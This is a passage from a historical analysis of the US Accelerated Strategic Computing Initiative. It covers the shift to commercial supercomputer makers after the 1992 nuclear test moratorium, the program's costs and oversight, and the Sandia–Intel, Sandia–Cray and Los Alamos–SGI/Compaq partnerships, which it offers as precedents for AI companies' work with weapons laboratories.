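# The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent for AI companies' partnerships with nuclear weapons laboratories

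## Why nuclear weapons laboratories turned to commercial computer makers after 1992

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was a United States government program to simulate nuclear weapons on computers far faster than any that existed when it began in 1995. The Department of Energy ran it through its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. Laboratory staff wrote the simulation software, while Intel, IBM, Silicon Graphics (SGI) and other companies built the machines. The program continues as Advanced Simulation and Computing under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that has overseen the laboratories since 2000.

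The same laboratories now have arrangements with companies that make frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under ASCI, the laboratories had already made a weapons mission depend on commercial products, and enough years have passed to see how those partnerships turned out.

Much of the public record of ASCI's early years comes from a single book, Larzelere's *Delivering Insight* (2009), which draws on program documents and interviews with more than forty participants. But Larzelere had helped lead the program at its start, Livermore paid for the book, and a board of laboratory staff reviewed the drafts. Even the program's own 25-year report (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023) acknowledges its debt to him. The best outside check is *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a critical review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

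### The end of nuclear testing

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the first in July 1945 and the last in September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium through an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell to a spending bill. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* describes a nine-month pause followed by three and a quarter years in which the government could hold up to 15 more tests. The US Code text reproduced on CustomsMobile bars tests after September 30, 1996 unless another country tests first. Larzelere credits the moratorium to President George H. W. Bush, while GAO credits Congress. GAO's account is better supported, since the ban is in an act of Congress.

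President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, so the 15 permitted tests never took place. On August 11, 1995, he backed a "zero-yield" Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which his administration read as forbidding any underground test with a nuclear yield, however small. He signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate has never ratified it. When he announced his support in 1995, Clinton relied on an assurance from the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors that they could maintain the deterrent without testing, through a program they called science-based stockpile stewardship.

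Stockpile stewardship means keeping existing warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. It combined new facilities for laboratory experiments, closer inspection of the aging weapons, and simulation, which was ASCI's job. When Clinton gave his speech, ASCI had not yet received its first budget.

The department had by then asked for an outside opinion on stewardship from JASON, a group of mostly university scientists who study technical questions for the government each summer. JASON's report, *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), was published that November. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a critique for the citizens' group Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) complained that many of the JASON members, including the chairman, Sidney Drell, had close ties to the department. He also complained that the department had not asked them which projects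 were essential, or what each would yield for its cost. The second complaint is more damaging for ASCI, because a favorable opinion of stewardship as a whole gives no reason to think that its most expensive computers were necessary.

A further JASON study in 1995, on nuclear testing itself, again supported the program. JASON expected stewardship to produce valuable data and keep experienced weapons scientists in their jobs, but warned that accumulated changes in aging components might cause concern over the longer term. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed the test ban, pointed out that Drell had chaired a panel in 1990 that found tests necessary, and that he still held that view in 1992. This is a fair criticism of his consistency, but by 1995 the country had stopped developing new warheads, which removed one of the main reasons to test.

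Others doubted that maintaining old warheads required anything so elaborate. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* argued that inspection, analysis and remanufacture could maintain a stockpile for at least several decades, and that American-style stewardship was only one way to do it. The Senate Armed Services Committee also strongly questioned the science-based approach, according to a mid-1995 program newsletter that Larzelere reprints. Early information suggested that the committee saw underground tests and "hydronuclear" experiments, which have a tiny nuclear yield, as the only near-term alternatives.

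### What simulation had to replace

Weapons designers had used computers since 1945, but they usually relied on a nuclear test for the final judgment. GAO gives three reasons why small computers had been good enough. Key components were so symmetrical that a one- or two-dimensional model could represent the whole component. Designers did not need to model all the physics, because a test would resolve any uncertainties. And new, tested weapons replaced old ones before the old ones reached the end of their design lives.

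After 1992, warheads would stay in service longer than their designers had planned. Replacement parts would often differ from the originals because many of the original manufacturing processes no longer existed. The older computer programs also contained correction factors that scientists had fitted to the results of past tests, and there was much less reason to trust these factors once a weapon's materials had aged or a part had changed. The laboratories therefore wanted three-dimensional simulations that calculated more of the physics directly.

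Old test data became, if anything, more important once there were no new tests, because the archive was the only record of complete weapons working and so the only full-scale standard for judging a new simulation program. Scientists could simulate a test from decades earlier and compare the output with the measurements taken at the time. But no archive could contain a test of a warhead at an age that no warhead had reached. Laboratory experiments were supposed to fill part of the gap, but a panel of outside experts that reviewed ASCI in March 1999 was not sure that they did. The presentations it heard gave no sign of a close link between the experiments and the software work.

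The laboratories also needed people who could interpret the archive. According to a 1999 commission on weapons expertise that GAO cites, more than 60 percent of the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65 years old, and a new designer had to work with an experienced one for at least five years. Larzelere writes that the last group with test experience would begin to retire around 2005. The department therefore wanted ASCI's computers and programs ready by 2004, while people who remembered the tests could still judge whether the simulations looked right.

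### The speed target

In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, calculated how fast a computer the laboratories would need. In a note that Larzelere reproduces, they measured speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops. A megaflops is a million flops, a gigaflops a billion and a teraflops a trillion.

1. A two-dimensional simulation of one stage of a weapon's operation took 500 hours on a Cray YMP, a supercomputer of the time with a peak speed of 333 megaflops.
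2. Three dimensions would multiply the work by 1,000, to 500,000 hours.
3. Better physics in place of the fitted factors would multiply it by about another 100, to 50 million hours.
4. An analyst can reasonably wait about 100 hours for an answer, so the job needs the equivalent of 500,000 Cray YMPs.
5. 500,000 times 333 megaflops is about 167 teraflops.

Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the calculation, and ASCI's managers settled on 100 teraflops after allowing for more efficient programming. Christensen and McMillan saw this as the threshold below which scientists could not tell whether a strange result came from rounding and coarse resolution or from real physics that nobody had anticipated.

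The figure is a rough estimate, since two of its factors are round powers of ten and, according to the note, later research would push it both up and down. It is also sensitive to the factors chosen. In GAO's account, better physics multiplies the work by 100,000, on top of the thousandfold increase for three dimensions, which would bring the requirement to about 167,000 teraflops. GAO's staff most likely mistook the combined factor (1,000 times 100) for the physics factor alone.

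Reaching 100 teraflops required computers to improve much faster than the industry's usual pace. An early plan from July 1994 described increasing memory and speed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Doing that in the nine years from 1995 to 2004 would take about ten doublings, or one every 11 months. The industry's usual yardstick was Moore's law, popularly stated as a doubling of chip performance every 18 months at constant cost. At that rate, performance would double six times in nine years, a 64-fold gain.

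The laboratories' real starting speeds differed a good deal. In January 1995 the fastest American machine was Sandia's Intel Paragon, which reached 143 gigaflops on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large system of equations. Larzelere puts Livermore's most powerful computer at 13.7 gigaflops.

| Starting point in 1995 | Gain needed for 100 teraflops | Doubling time over nine years |
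|---|---|---|
| Round figure in the 1994 plan | 1,000-fold | 10.8 months |
| Sandia, 143 gigaflops | about 700-fold | 11.4 months |
| Livermore, 13.7 gigaflops | about 7,300-fold | 8.4 months |
| Moore's law, for comparison | (64-fold gain) | 18 months |

These comparisons are rough because they set measured speeds against a target that Christensen and McMillan derived from peak speed, but the conclusion does not depend on the details. If speeds had doubled every 18 months, the successor to Sandia's computer would have run at about 9 teraflops in 2004, and the laboratories would not have had 100 teraflops until about 2009.

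GAO reports a much larger increase in computing capability, 100,000-fold. An increase of that size to 100 teraflops implies a starting point of one gigaflops, about the speed of three of Christensen and McMillan's Crays, so the figure cannot be measured from the best machines of 1995. In its reply to GAO, the department explained where the gain would come from. Most of it, up to 10,000-fold, would come from making some 10,000 processors work on one problem, with help from better algorithms. Faster individual processors would supply only the remaining factor of ten or so. ASCI could therefore buy the chip industry's processors in enormous numbers rather than make better ones itself, if someone could get them to work together.

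### Buying from an industry in trouble

Two officials, Victor Reis and Gil Weigand, shaped the program. Reis became the department's Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs, in charge of the weapons complex, in August 1993. He told Larzelere in 2005 that he had been instructed to shrink the complex in an orderly way and had decided that his first task was to save the laboratories. The test ban gave him the reason to save them. The technical case for ASCI may still be sound, but the laboratories that worked out how much computing they needed also depended on a large new task for their future. Weigand, an engineer from Sandia who had managed supercomputing projects at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, became ASCI's first director in late 1994.

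For years the laboratories had bought whatever supercomputers manufacturers offered, most often from Cray Research. Cray's machines used custom vector processors, which apply one operation to a long row of numbers at once. ASCI's planners thought this design was near its limits. The alternative was parallel processing, which splits a calculation among hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors. Each has its own memory and exchanges data with the others over an internal network. The chips were cheap because personal computer sales paid for their development. Many specialists doubted that anyone could program such a machine effectively, or that one with so many parts would run for long without breaking down.

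The weak market for supercomputers was another reason the laboratories turned to commercial computer makers. Manufacturers had designed their largest computers for the government, their best customer, and commercial buyers had little use for them. When defense spending fell after the Cold War, little of the market remained. In September 1994 nine companies presented papers at a workshop in Santa Fe where Reis introduced ASCI. By the following March, Larzelere writes, virtually all of them had closed, were in financial trouble or earned most of their revenue from other products. SGI bought Cray Research in February 1996.

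Reis and Weigand concluded that a supplier to the weapons program had to be able to stay in business without it. ASCI would therefore use commodity parts, which companies already made for a mass market, and spend public money on connecting them at a scale no commercial customer wanted. The laboratories would also help design the computers, where before they had only placed orders. Reis visited chief executives to make the case, and Lou Gerstner of IBM promised his company's support.

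Relying on commercial computer makers had drawbacks for the laboratories. Companies that sold processors by the million designed them for the mass market, and the laboratories had to adapt to those designs. They also had to rework their software for parallel machines. And although the chips had a mass market, few customers wanted thousands of them in one machine.

The program also protected itself by using several suppliers. Intel built the first machine, for Sandia. SGI built one for Los Alamos, and IBM built another, of a different design, for Livermore. Officials told GAO that with competing vendors, at least one large computer should generally be available. The original, cheaper plan was to buy one new machine at a time, place each generation at a different laboratory, and have the other two laboratories use it remotely. The department dropped this plan because secure long-distance connections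 were not ready, and bought two 3-teraflops computers for almost $220 million together. The shortage of connections also made having several suppliers less useful, because if a company failed one laboratory, scientists there could not easily move their work to another laboratory's machine.

An early outline, Netlib's *U.S. Department of Energy's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, lists planned steps of 1.8, 3, 10, 30 and 100 teraflops. Speaking at Los Alamos in February 1998, Clinton promised a 100-teraflops computer by 2004 and announced a budget request of $517 million for the coming year, according to Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998).

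### What it cost, and who kept count

ASCI's budget grew quickly. The president requested $45 million for fiscal year 1996, and Congress gave $85 million. By 2001 the annual budget had reached $747 million. The Netlib outline describes a five-year, $1 billion program. The department's estimate for fiscal years 1996 through 2001 rose from $1.7 billion in 1995 to $2.9 billion by 1999. GAO's *Information Technology*, a 1998 review, reported an estimate of about $4 billion through 2010. A year later the estimate was $5.2 billion through 2004 alone.

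Of the $5.2 billion, the department expected to spend only $776 million, about 15 percent, on computers and $3.9 billion on software and supporting technology such as networks, data storage and displays. It planned to spend another $251 million on new buildings, $218 million on university research and $60 million on coordination between the laboratories.

In its 1999 review, GAO complained that nobody could tell how well the program was going, though it did not dispute the need for it. The strategic plan dated from 1996, the annual plans were incomplete, and most milestones lacked criteria for completion. One milestone, called "micro-aging" in the plans, was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials did not recognize it and thought it must be Sandia's. Sandia officials believed they had met it but could not say exactly what it had required. The Department of Energy tracked total spending at each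 laboratory but did not compare the cost of individual projects with their estimates. GAO's *Department of Energy*, testimony from July 1999, added that the department had spent about $826 million on supercomputers between 1994 and 1997, and that its laboratories had used only about 59 percent of their supercomputing capacity.

GAO recommended that the department set up a proper system for planning and tracking progress, track costs by project, and designate ASCI a "strategic system", a status that brings oversight at the top of the department. In a reply signed by Reis, the department accepted the first recommendation and promised new plans and quarterly reports. It refused the designation, as it had when GAO proposed it in 1998, arguing that the status was meant for physical assets and would duplicate existing reviews. It also refused to track costs by project, arguing that research managers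 need to be able to move money from approaches that don't work to ones that do. In its defense, it quoted the March 1999 panel, which had called the hardware effort world class and praised the management.

The two sides were closer on the facts about costs than they sounded. The reply says outright that the department intentionally did not track costs by project, and their disagreement was over whether that mattered.

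In the reply, officials also attributed almost all of the growth in cost to the test ban. They said they had asked in 1995 for money for a thousandfold increase in computing, and that the zero-yield decision that August then forced a much larger program. This claim has some merit, and GAO accepted it as part of the explanation. But it fits badly with Larzelere's chronology, in which Christensen and McMillan made their calculation in 1994 and, by January 1995, seven months before Clinton's announcement, managers had the goal of 100 teraflops. Larzelere also says that the first plans underestimated the tools scientists would need to make sense of the results, the difficulty of using the machines from a distance, and the work of checking that the simulations were correct. The program added new parts to address all three after a review in 1997. These look like ordinary planning errors for a project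 without precedent. It is hard to say how much of the extra $1.2 billion came from the test ban and how much from the errors, and the department chose not to keep the project accounts that might have settled the question.

### Four questions for the partnerships

The program's design leaves four questions to put to each of its partnerships, and to the laboratories' present dealings with AI companies.

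One issue is dependence, or how badly either partner would suffer if the other left or changed its product or terms. Reis and Weigand wanted suppliers that could survive without the weapons program, but such suppliers could also leave it. Another issue is secrecy, including how much companies and universities could learn and who decided. The weapons complex had kept outside suppliers at a distance for decades, and Reis told the Santa Fe workshop that ASCI would have to be much more open.

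Another question is spillover, the commercial or scientific use of what the weapons program paid to develop. Christensen promised such uses as early as 1992, in a proposal that mentioned car design and new materials, and ASCI's purchasing model was based on the assumption that companies would sell related products elsewhere. The last question is mission creep, the spread of a program to purposes that nobody agreed to at the start. ASCI's stated task was to care for existing warheads, but the National Academies described its goal as including the simulation of new weapons designs.

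## Sandia with Intel and Cray: ASCI Red and Red Storm

The first ASCI computer went to Sandia, the laboratory that the test ban affected least. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, which engineers can generally check without a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos and Livermore handle the nuclear parts, and Larzelere writes that their computing directors came to a planning meeting near Santa Fe in January 1995 expecting to get the first machine. Weigand told them it would go to Sandia. According to Ballance's *The Sandia HPC Story* (2008), Sandia had been running massively parallel computers since 1987. Its computing director, Ed Barsis, thought he could have one running at a teraflops by the end of 1996, about seven times the speed of the fastest American computer of the day.

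### Intel builds ASCI Red

ASCI did not yet have a budget, so the department took $15 million from a technology transfer fund. It could spend that money only on work that would benefit American industry as well as the weapons program. Sandia asked for bids in April 1995 and gave companies 30 days to answer. Intel, the maker of Sandia's Paragon, beat Cray Research, IBM and nCube to a $46 million contract, according to Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995). Sandia later put the price at $55 million. Barsis told Larzelere that if the machine fell short of its specifications, Intel had to keep delivering hardware until it met them.

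ASCI Red had 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, which Intel was then selling for desktop computers. *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer*, by the Intel engineers Mattson and Henry, gives each processor a peak speed of 200 megaflops. Of these processors, 9,072 did the calculating, so the machine had a peak of about 1.8 teraflops. The memory modules were standard too. But no mass-market network could join more than 4,500 nodes (pairs of processors with their own memory), so Intel designed two special chips, one to connect each node to the network and the other to route messages across the machine.

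Sandia supplied the basis for the operating system on ASCI Red's compute nodes. On the older Paragon, Intel's operating system had worked badly at large sizes because its buffers filled the whole memory as the number of processors grew. Within four months, Sandia had its own small operating system running on the Paragon. For ASCI Red, Intel adapted a later version that Sandia had written with the University of New Mexico. It took up less than half a megabyte on each compute node and did little except run the user's program. Separate nodes ran ordinary Unix for people logging in.

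ASCI Red passed one teraflops at Intel's plant in Beaverton, Oregon, in early December 1996, and Intel showed the result to government officials on December 11. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* gives the speed as 1.06 teraflops on 7,264 processors, about 73 percent of their combined peak. The previous record was 368 gigaflops, set by a special-purpose Japanese machine. Many computer scientists had not expected a computer to reach one teraflops before 2000, and a columnist for the newsletter HPCWire had pictured ASCI Red abandoned in a dusty museum.

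Intel had set the record on Linpack, a test that suits such machines well, and Route Fifty had reported in 1995 that very few real applications were likely to reach a teraflops. ASCI Red's reliability is better evidence that the approach worked. Its designers expected a hardware fault to interrupt the machine every 27 hours on average, but it ran for several hundred hours between interruptions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Within months of its arrival, Sandia scientists also won a major computing prize with a simulation of how shipping containers for nuclear weapons would hold up in an accident.

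Barsis had ordered a bigger network than the first processors needed, so that Sandia could upgrade them later. In 1999, faster Pentium II chips raised the machine's peak to 3.2 teraflops. It was first on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, from June 1997 to June 2000. Sandia stopped using it in the autumn of 2005, when it ranked 276th, and about 30 people from Sandia and Intel held a mock wake in June 2006. Sandia had the hardware "reduced to rubble for security reasons", in Ballance's words.

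### Classified and unclassified work on one machine

Sandia wanted ASCI Red for both classified weapons work and unclassified science. Intel therefore put most of the compute nodes in the middle of the room and a smaller block of nodes at each end, and gave each end its own terabyte of disk storage. Eight "disconnect cabinets" stood between the middle and the two ends, and operators could unplug the network cables there.

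Operators normally kept one end unplugged. The middle and the connected end formed a large computer, and the unplugged end formed a separate, small one with a speed of about 400 gigaflops. To move the large computer from unclassified to classified work, they unplugged the unclassified end and connected the classified one. Secret files stayed on the disks at the classified end, and no cable joined those disks to the unclassified side.

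This method has the advantage of not relying on software to keep secrets in. But it required a second set of disks, and the largest calculations could not use the small computer's share of the machine, a little over a fifth. It was still a great improvement on the Paragon. In *After the storm the supercomputer that saved Cray*, an article in the data-center trade magazine DCD, Sandia manager John Noe recalled that his staff had to take the Paragon partly apart and turn it off, and that they lost components every time.

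### Why Intel left

Intel had already closed the division that built ASCI Red by the time the machine started work, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Larzelere puts Intel's exit slightly later, within a year of delivery. Intel probably made the decision before either date. While Intel was still building ASCI Red, the trade news site Tech Monitor reported that Intel would stop taking orders for the Paragon at the end of September and support existing users only through 2001. It would sell smaller versions of ASCI Red, but only through other companies.

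Stephen Wheat, who had moved from Sandia to Intel to help design ASCI Red, said that Intel left the supercomputer business to avoid competing with its own customers. Intel made its money by selling processors to computer manufacturers, and its supercomputer division competed with any of them that wanted to sell large parallel machines. The plan to sell only through other companies fits this explanation.

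Low profits probably mattered as well. Another report in Tech Monitor describes a unit that depended heavily on DARPA research money and sold mostly to defense laboratories, in a market that had stopped growing. Intel also decided to stop making military versions of its chips and planned to ship the last in December 1998. Its marketing manager explained that commercial parts were far more lucrative, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Intel set to quit military business*. A preference for bigger markets explains both withdrawals, while competition with customers can't explain the one from military chips.

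Intel's exit did little harm to ASCI Red. Sandia took over the hardware maintenance, and Jim Tomkins, one of its computer designers, said that the machine stayed as reliable as before. Sandia already understood the software because it had written much of it. The machine could still be upgraded in 1999 because Intel kept making Pentium chips for its other customers. Sandia and Intel also stayed on good terms, and Intel licensed the Pentium design to Sandia for a version that could withstand radiation, as described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs to develop custom, radiation-hardened Pentium® processor*.

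ASCI Red was the only one of its kind, and Sandia was left without a successor because nobody was selling one that could run the same programs equally well. From 1997 Sandia tried building a large computer itself from commercial workstations and network parts. By November 2003 that machine had reached 997 gigaflops on Linpack, slightly less than ASCI Red had reached seven years earlier. The comparison is a little unfair because the newer machine was a research project that Sandia enlarged in stages, but it suggests that a laboratory could not easily replace a company's engineers.

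The technology transfer money also had a mixed result. Intel offered other manufacturers the parallel technology it had developed, but did not stay in the market to sell the product itself.

### Sandia designs Red Storm and Cray builds it

Sandia designed its next computer before looking for a company to build it. Tomkins and Bill Camp, a Sandia director, specified a parallel machine, which they named Red Storm, made mainly of commodity parts, with a fast network and the same kind of small operating system as ASCI Red. Two companies bid, including Cray. Sandia first met with them on September 11, 2001, but the visitors had to leave when the military base where Sandia is located went on high alert. Neither bid was what Sandia wanted.

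The Cray that bid had until 2000 been Tera Computer, a small Seattle firm. SGI had bought the original company, Cray Research, in 1996 and then canceled the successor to the T3E, a parallel machine that Sandia's designers admired. In 2000 Tera bought what remained of the business for $50.3 million in cash and a million shares, and renamed itself Cray Inc. Cray's *Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2002* (2003), its annual report to US securities regulators, put its share of the market for the most expensive supercomputers at 6 percent in 2001. Cray was counting on the X1, a new computer with custom vector processors, and offered Sandia that line.

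Sandia had few alternatives, because Intel would not return and Camp considered IBM committed to another type of machine. Over the following year, Sandia persuaded Cray to build a machine quite different from its main product. Rob Leland, the Sandia manager responsible, later said, "It only worked because they were at risk of going out of business," according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Storm supercomputer exits world stage*.

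The records from 2002 suggest that he exaggerated. Cray made a net profit of $5.4 million that year and had just completed four profitable quarters in a row. Sandia vice-president Frank Figueroa had a stronger objection, that the project was bigger than the company's net worth. Cray reported shareholders' equity of $83.6 million at the end of 2002, slightly less than the price of Red Storm, although the stock market valued the company at well over twice that.

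Sandia chose Cray in June 2002 and signed the full contract, for about $90 million, that autumn. Larzelere gives the date as July 2004, but Cray had by then been working on the machine for two years. Two of the contract's terms addressed past problems with Intel and possible problems with Cray.

- Cray had to sell a commercial computer based on Red Storm. Noe explained that Sandia wanted more than one supplier to choose from in future.
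- Sandia paid a fixed price in monthly installments, each tied to a piece of finished work. It usually paid a little at the start and most of the money on delivery, but Noe said that Cray could not have paid its staff and bought parts on those terms.

The installments were a sensible change from the ASCI Red contract. Intel's obligation to keep delivering hardware was valuable, but the same obligation would be worth little if a supplier went bankrupt. Smaller payments for finished work limited how much Sandia could lose.

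For Red Storm, Sandia designed the overall architecture, Cray designed the network chip and built the hardware, and both wrote system software. AMD, a competitor of Intel, supplied the processors. The machine was to have a peak of about 40 teraflops, some 13 times ASCI Red's, and Sandia expected it to be at least seven times as powerful on actual weapons problems. Cray normally took four or five years to develop a supercomputer, but Sandia wanted this one in less than two.

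The schedule slipped from fiscal year 2004 to early 2005, and the machine arrived unfinished. It had no management software to start it up and no working software for communication between processors, so Sandia's researchers wrote both. Steve Scott, Cray's chief technology officer, told DCD that making the machine stable took another two years. Sandia would have been in serious trouble if its expertise had been limited to buying computers.

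Cray was also in difficulty by then. Its product revenue fell to $9.5 million in the second quarter of 2004, from $46.0 million a year earlier, and its accumulated losses grew by $58 million in the first half of that year. Leland remembered 2004 as so tense that he nearly moved his family to Seattle. His and Noe's memories of a company close to failure fit this period much better than 2002. But Noe's recollection that Red Storm was essentially Cray's only cash flow overstates the case, because the company was also earning over $12 million a quarter from services.

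### What Sandia used Red Storm for

Red Storm had a more flexible version of ASCI Red's disconnect cabinets. Large mechanical switches could assign the whole machine to classified or unclassified work, or divide it between them. Tomkins's *Red Storm* (2008), a set of slides for a Cray workshop, gives as the main rule that no part that changes sides may keep any data written on the classified side. The processing cabinets contained no hard drives. Switching took about an hour. ASCI Red had been able to switch without restarting, but Red Storm still could not as of 2008.

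This arrangement made it easy to give the computer other work. Scientists modeled the climate on the unclassified side, while Sandia's list of classified uses went beyond nuclear weapons to cyber defense, threats to space systems and image processing. In early 2008 Red Storm simulated thousands of ways to hit a failing American spy satellite with a missile, and the Navy shot the satellite down that February. DCD reports that China and Russia called the operation a cover for testing an anti-satellite weapon.

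This is a mild case of mission creep. Tomkins lists a mixture of classified and unclassified computing among the original requirements, so the climate work was no surprise. The satellite job had nothing to do with ASCI's stated task, but it was short and Sandia kept the machine throughout.

### From Red Storm to the Cray XT line

Cray announced a product line based on Red Storm in October 2003, according to its *Form 10-K for the Year Ended 12/31/2003*, more than a year before Sandia had its own machine. The first model was the XT3, followed by the XT4 and XT5, then the XE line and, in 2012, the XC. Sandia upgraded Red Storm twice, to 124 teraflops in 2006 and 284 in 2008, as AMD put more processors on each chip.

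By the time Red Storm retired in 2012, it had 124 successor systems at 70 sites, and sales of the design and its successors had passed $1 billion. The customers were mostly public institutions. R&D World's *Clear Skies for Red Storm* lists 15 early sales, to US government agencies, universities and buyers in Canada, England, Switzerland and Japan. One of the first large orders came from Oak Ridge, another Energy Department laboratory, which chose Cray in 2004 for a project worth more than $100 million that combined the X1 and Red Storm lines. Technology from the weapons program therefore did spread, but largely to science and weather forecasting, and governments paid for much of it.

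At the retirement party, Cray's chief executive, Peter Ungaro, said that the program had "saved Cray" and that almost everything the company did came from it. He was speaking to his hosts and an important customer, but the sales figures and Cray's weak 2004 results support his claim. Leland's claim that Cray's market share rose from 6 percent to 20 percent in four years is weaker evidence. The research firm IDC already put Cray's share at about 16 percent in 2003, according to InformationWeek's *Taking Stock*, and Cray had not yet shipped any Red Storm machines. If the figures cover the same class of computer, most of the increase came from the X1.

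### Does the size of the contract explain who stayed?

Dividing each contract's price by the supplier's revenue for the year shows roughly how much the contract mattered to the supplier. Tech Monitor reported that Cray took in $155.1 million in 2002, so Red Storm's $90 million price was equal to 58 percent of Cray's revenue that year. Sandia later gave the cost as about $72 million, which would make it 46 percent. ASCI Red's $55 million contract was equal to well under 1 percent of revenue for Intel, which was already the world's largest chip company and took in much more than $5.5 billion a year.

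| | ASCI Red, 1995 | Red Storm, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Intel | Cray |
| Contract price | $46 million to $55 million | $72 million to $90 million |
| Supplier's revenue that year | well above $5.5 billion | $155.1 million |
| Price divided by revenue | under 1 percent | 46 to 58 percent |
| What the supplier did next | closed the division | built a product line on the design |

The ratio overstates Red Storm's size in any one year, because Cray earned the money over about two and a half years. Spread evenly, $90 million comes to $36 million a year, or 23 percent of Cray's 2002 revenue. Cray reported that no customer supplied 10 percent of its revenue in 2002, so Red Storm could have brought in at most about $15 million by the end of that year. But even the lowest of these full-year estimates is more than 20 times Intel's figure.

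The ratio predicts both outcomes correctly, although two cases prove little. IBM is a counterexample, because a contract of this size would have been a tiny part of its revenue too, yet it went on building computers for the weapons laboratories for many years. IBM sold a range of complete computers, so a large machine for a laboratory helped to advertise the others, whereas the same machine put Intel in competition with the companies that bought its chips. Intel still gave a similar reason years later, saying that it preferred to supply components to its partners and let them deal with the customer, according to The Next Platform's *Prime Contracting No Longer One Of Intel’s HPC Aspirations*.

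Cray made only supercomputers, so it had no other business to return to if it left supercomputing. Unlike Intel, it was also required by contract to sell the design. That requirement probably helped, but it could not create customers, and Cray might have sold the machine anyway once the X1 began to disappoint. Demand from other government laboratories may have mattered more. In 2002, US agencies already accounted for 79 percent of Cray's revenue, directly or through other companies.

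The ratio is more useful as a measure of bargaining power. Sandia could tell Cray to abandon its favorite design and could send its own staff to supervise the work, which it could not do with Intel. But a high ratio also meant that Sandia's project could fail if Cray ran out of money for unrelated reasons, as nearly happened when X1 sales fell. Unlike Intel, Cray needed Sandia's help to stay in business. Cray went on selling descendants of Red Storm for years before Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought the company.

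## Los Alamos with SGI and Compaq: Blue Mountain and ASCI Q

Los Alamos and Livermore chose a different kind of computer from Sandia's because they doubted that Sandia's would sell. When the three laboratories' computing directors met at Livermore in March 1995, Barsis drew Sandia's design on the whiteboard in red, with thousands of small nodes that each had their own memory. Livermore's Bill McCurdy drew the alternative in blue, a cluster of larger machines that each had many processors sharing one memory. John Morrison of Los Alamos told Larzelere that his side thought Sandia's design was effective but did not expect the market to support it. The program took the names ASCI Red and ASCI Blue from the two colors.

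Intel's exit soon supported their view of the market. But SGI and Compaq, which built the next two machines for Los Alamos, were not secure suppliers either.

### SGI's shared memory

The department asked for bids on ASCI Blue in February 1996. It wanted a peak of 3 teraflops, and at least 1 teraflops on a fluid-dynamics program closer to the laboratories' real work than Linpack was. Many of the other specifications were targets that bidders could trade off against one another. SGI bought the financially troubled Cray Research the same month, and the department extended the deadline so that the two could bid jointly.

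SGI proposed a single memory shared by 4,096 processors. Any processor could then read any data directly, and programmers would not have to write instructions for sending it between nodes. But SGI ran into technical difficulties, and the laboratory accepted a more modest machine. SGI's Cray subsidiary received $110.5 million, according to *LLNL receives teraflop Cray for non-destructive testing* (2002), a news item which has the wrong laboratory in its title.

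Los Alamos called the result Blue Mountain. It consisted of 48 SGI Origin 2000 computers with 128 processors each, or 6,144 in all. SGI had proposed that each shared memory serve 32 times as many processors. Processors within one Origin could exchange data through its shared memory, but programs had to send messages between Origins over a network called HIPPI, so programmers still had to divide up their calculations by hand.

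Blue Mountain had a peak of just over 3 teraflops and reached 1.6 teraflops on Linpack, about half its peak. The upgraded ASCI Red reached more than 70 percent of its peak. Larzelere says in one passage that Blue Mountain exceeded 3 teraflops on Linpack, but the measured figure is the 1.6 teraflops he gives a page later.

Route Fifty's *Battle of the Blues* (1998) describes a dispute between SGI and IBM, whose Blue Pacific at Livermore had a peak of 3.88 teraflops. SGI claimed 4.2 teraflops for Blue Mountain by linking it to a second SGI computer at Los Alamos, probably Nirvana, a one-teraflops machine for unclassified work. An SGI official also said that Blue Mountain had been fully operational for eight months, although Larzelere dates the complete delivery to early 1999.

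SGI's position worsened while Los Alamos was using Blue Mountain. It sold the Cray business in 2000, four years after buying it, and filed for bankruptcy in 2006 and again in 2009. Los Alamos was still running Blue Mountain in 2004, but no longer relied on it for its largest calculations by the time SGI failed. A supercomputer is useful for only about five years, so a laboratory can get through a supplier's slow decline if it can buy its next machine elsewhere. TOP500's *ORIGIN 2000* now lists an early Los Alamos Origin under HPE, SGI's eventual owner.

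### Compaq ends the Alpha chip

Los Alamos led the search for the next machine, which was to have a peak of 30 teraflops. The selection took 21 months, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *High-Performance Computing for National Security* (2002). Staff from all three laboratories and outside experts reviewed the business risks as well as the technology. They chose Compaq, which Daukantas called a new player in the program (*Compaq to construct 30-TFLOPS supercomputer*, 2000).

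The contract dates from July 25, 2000. In an announcement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *DOE Supercomputing & Test Simulation Programme* (2000), the government promised a computer called ASCI Q, with 11,968 processors, that would cost nearly $200 million and be in operation by early 2002. Q would consist of Compaq's AlphaServer computers, connected by a network from Quadrics, whose technology ASCI had paid to improve. Each AlphaServer had four Alpha processors, a line that Compaq had acquired in 1998 when it bought Digital Equipment Corporation.

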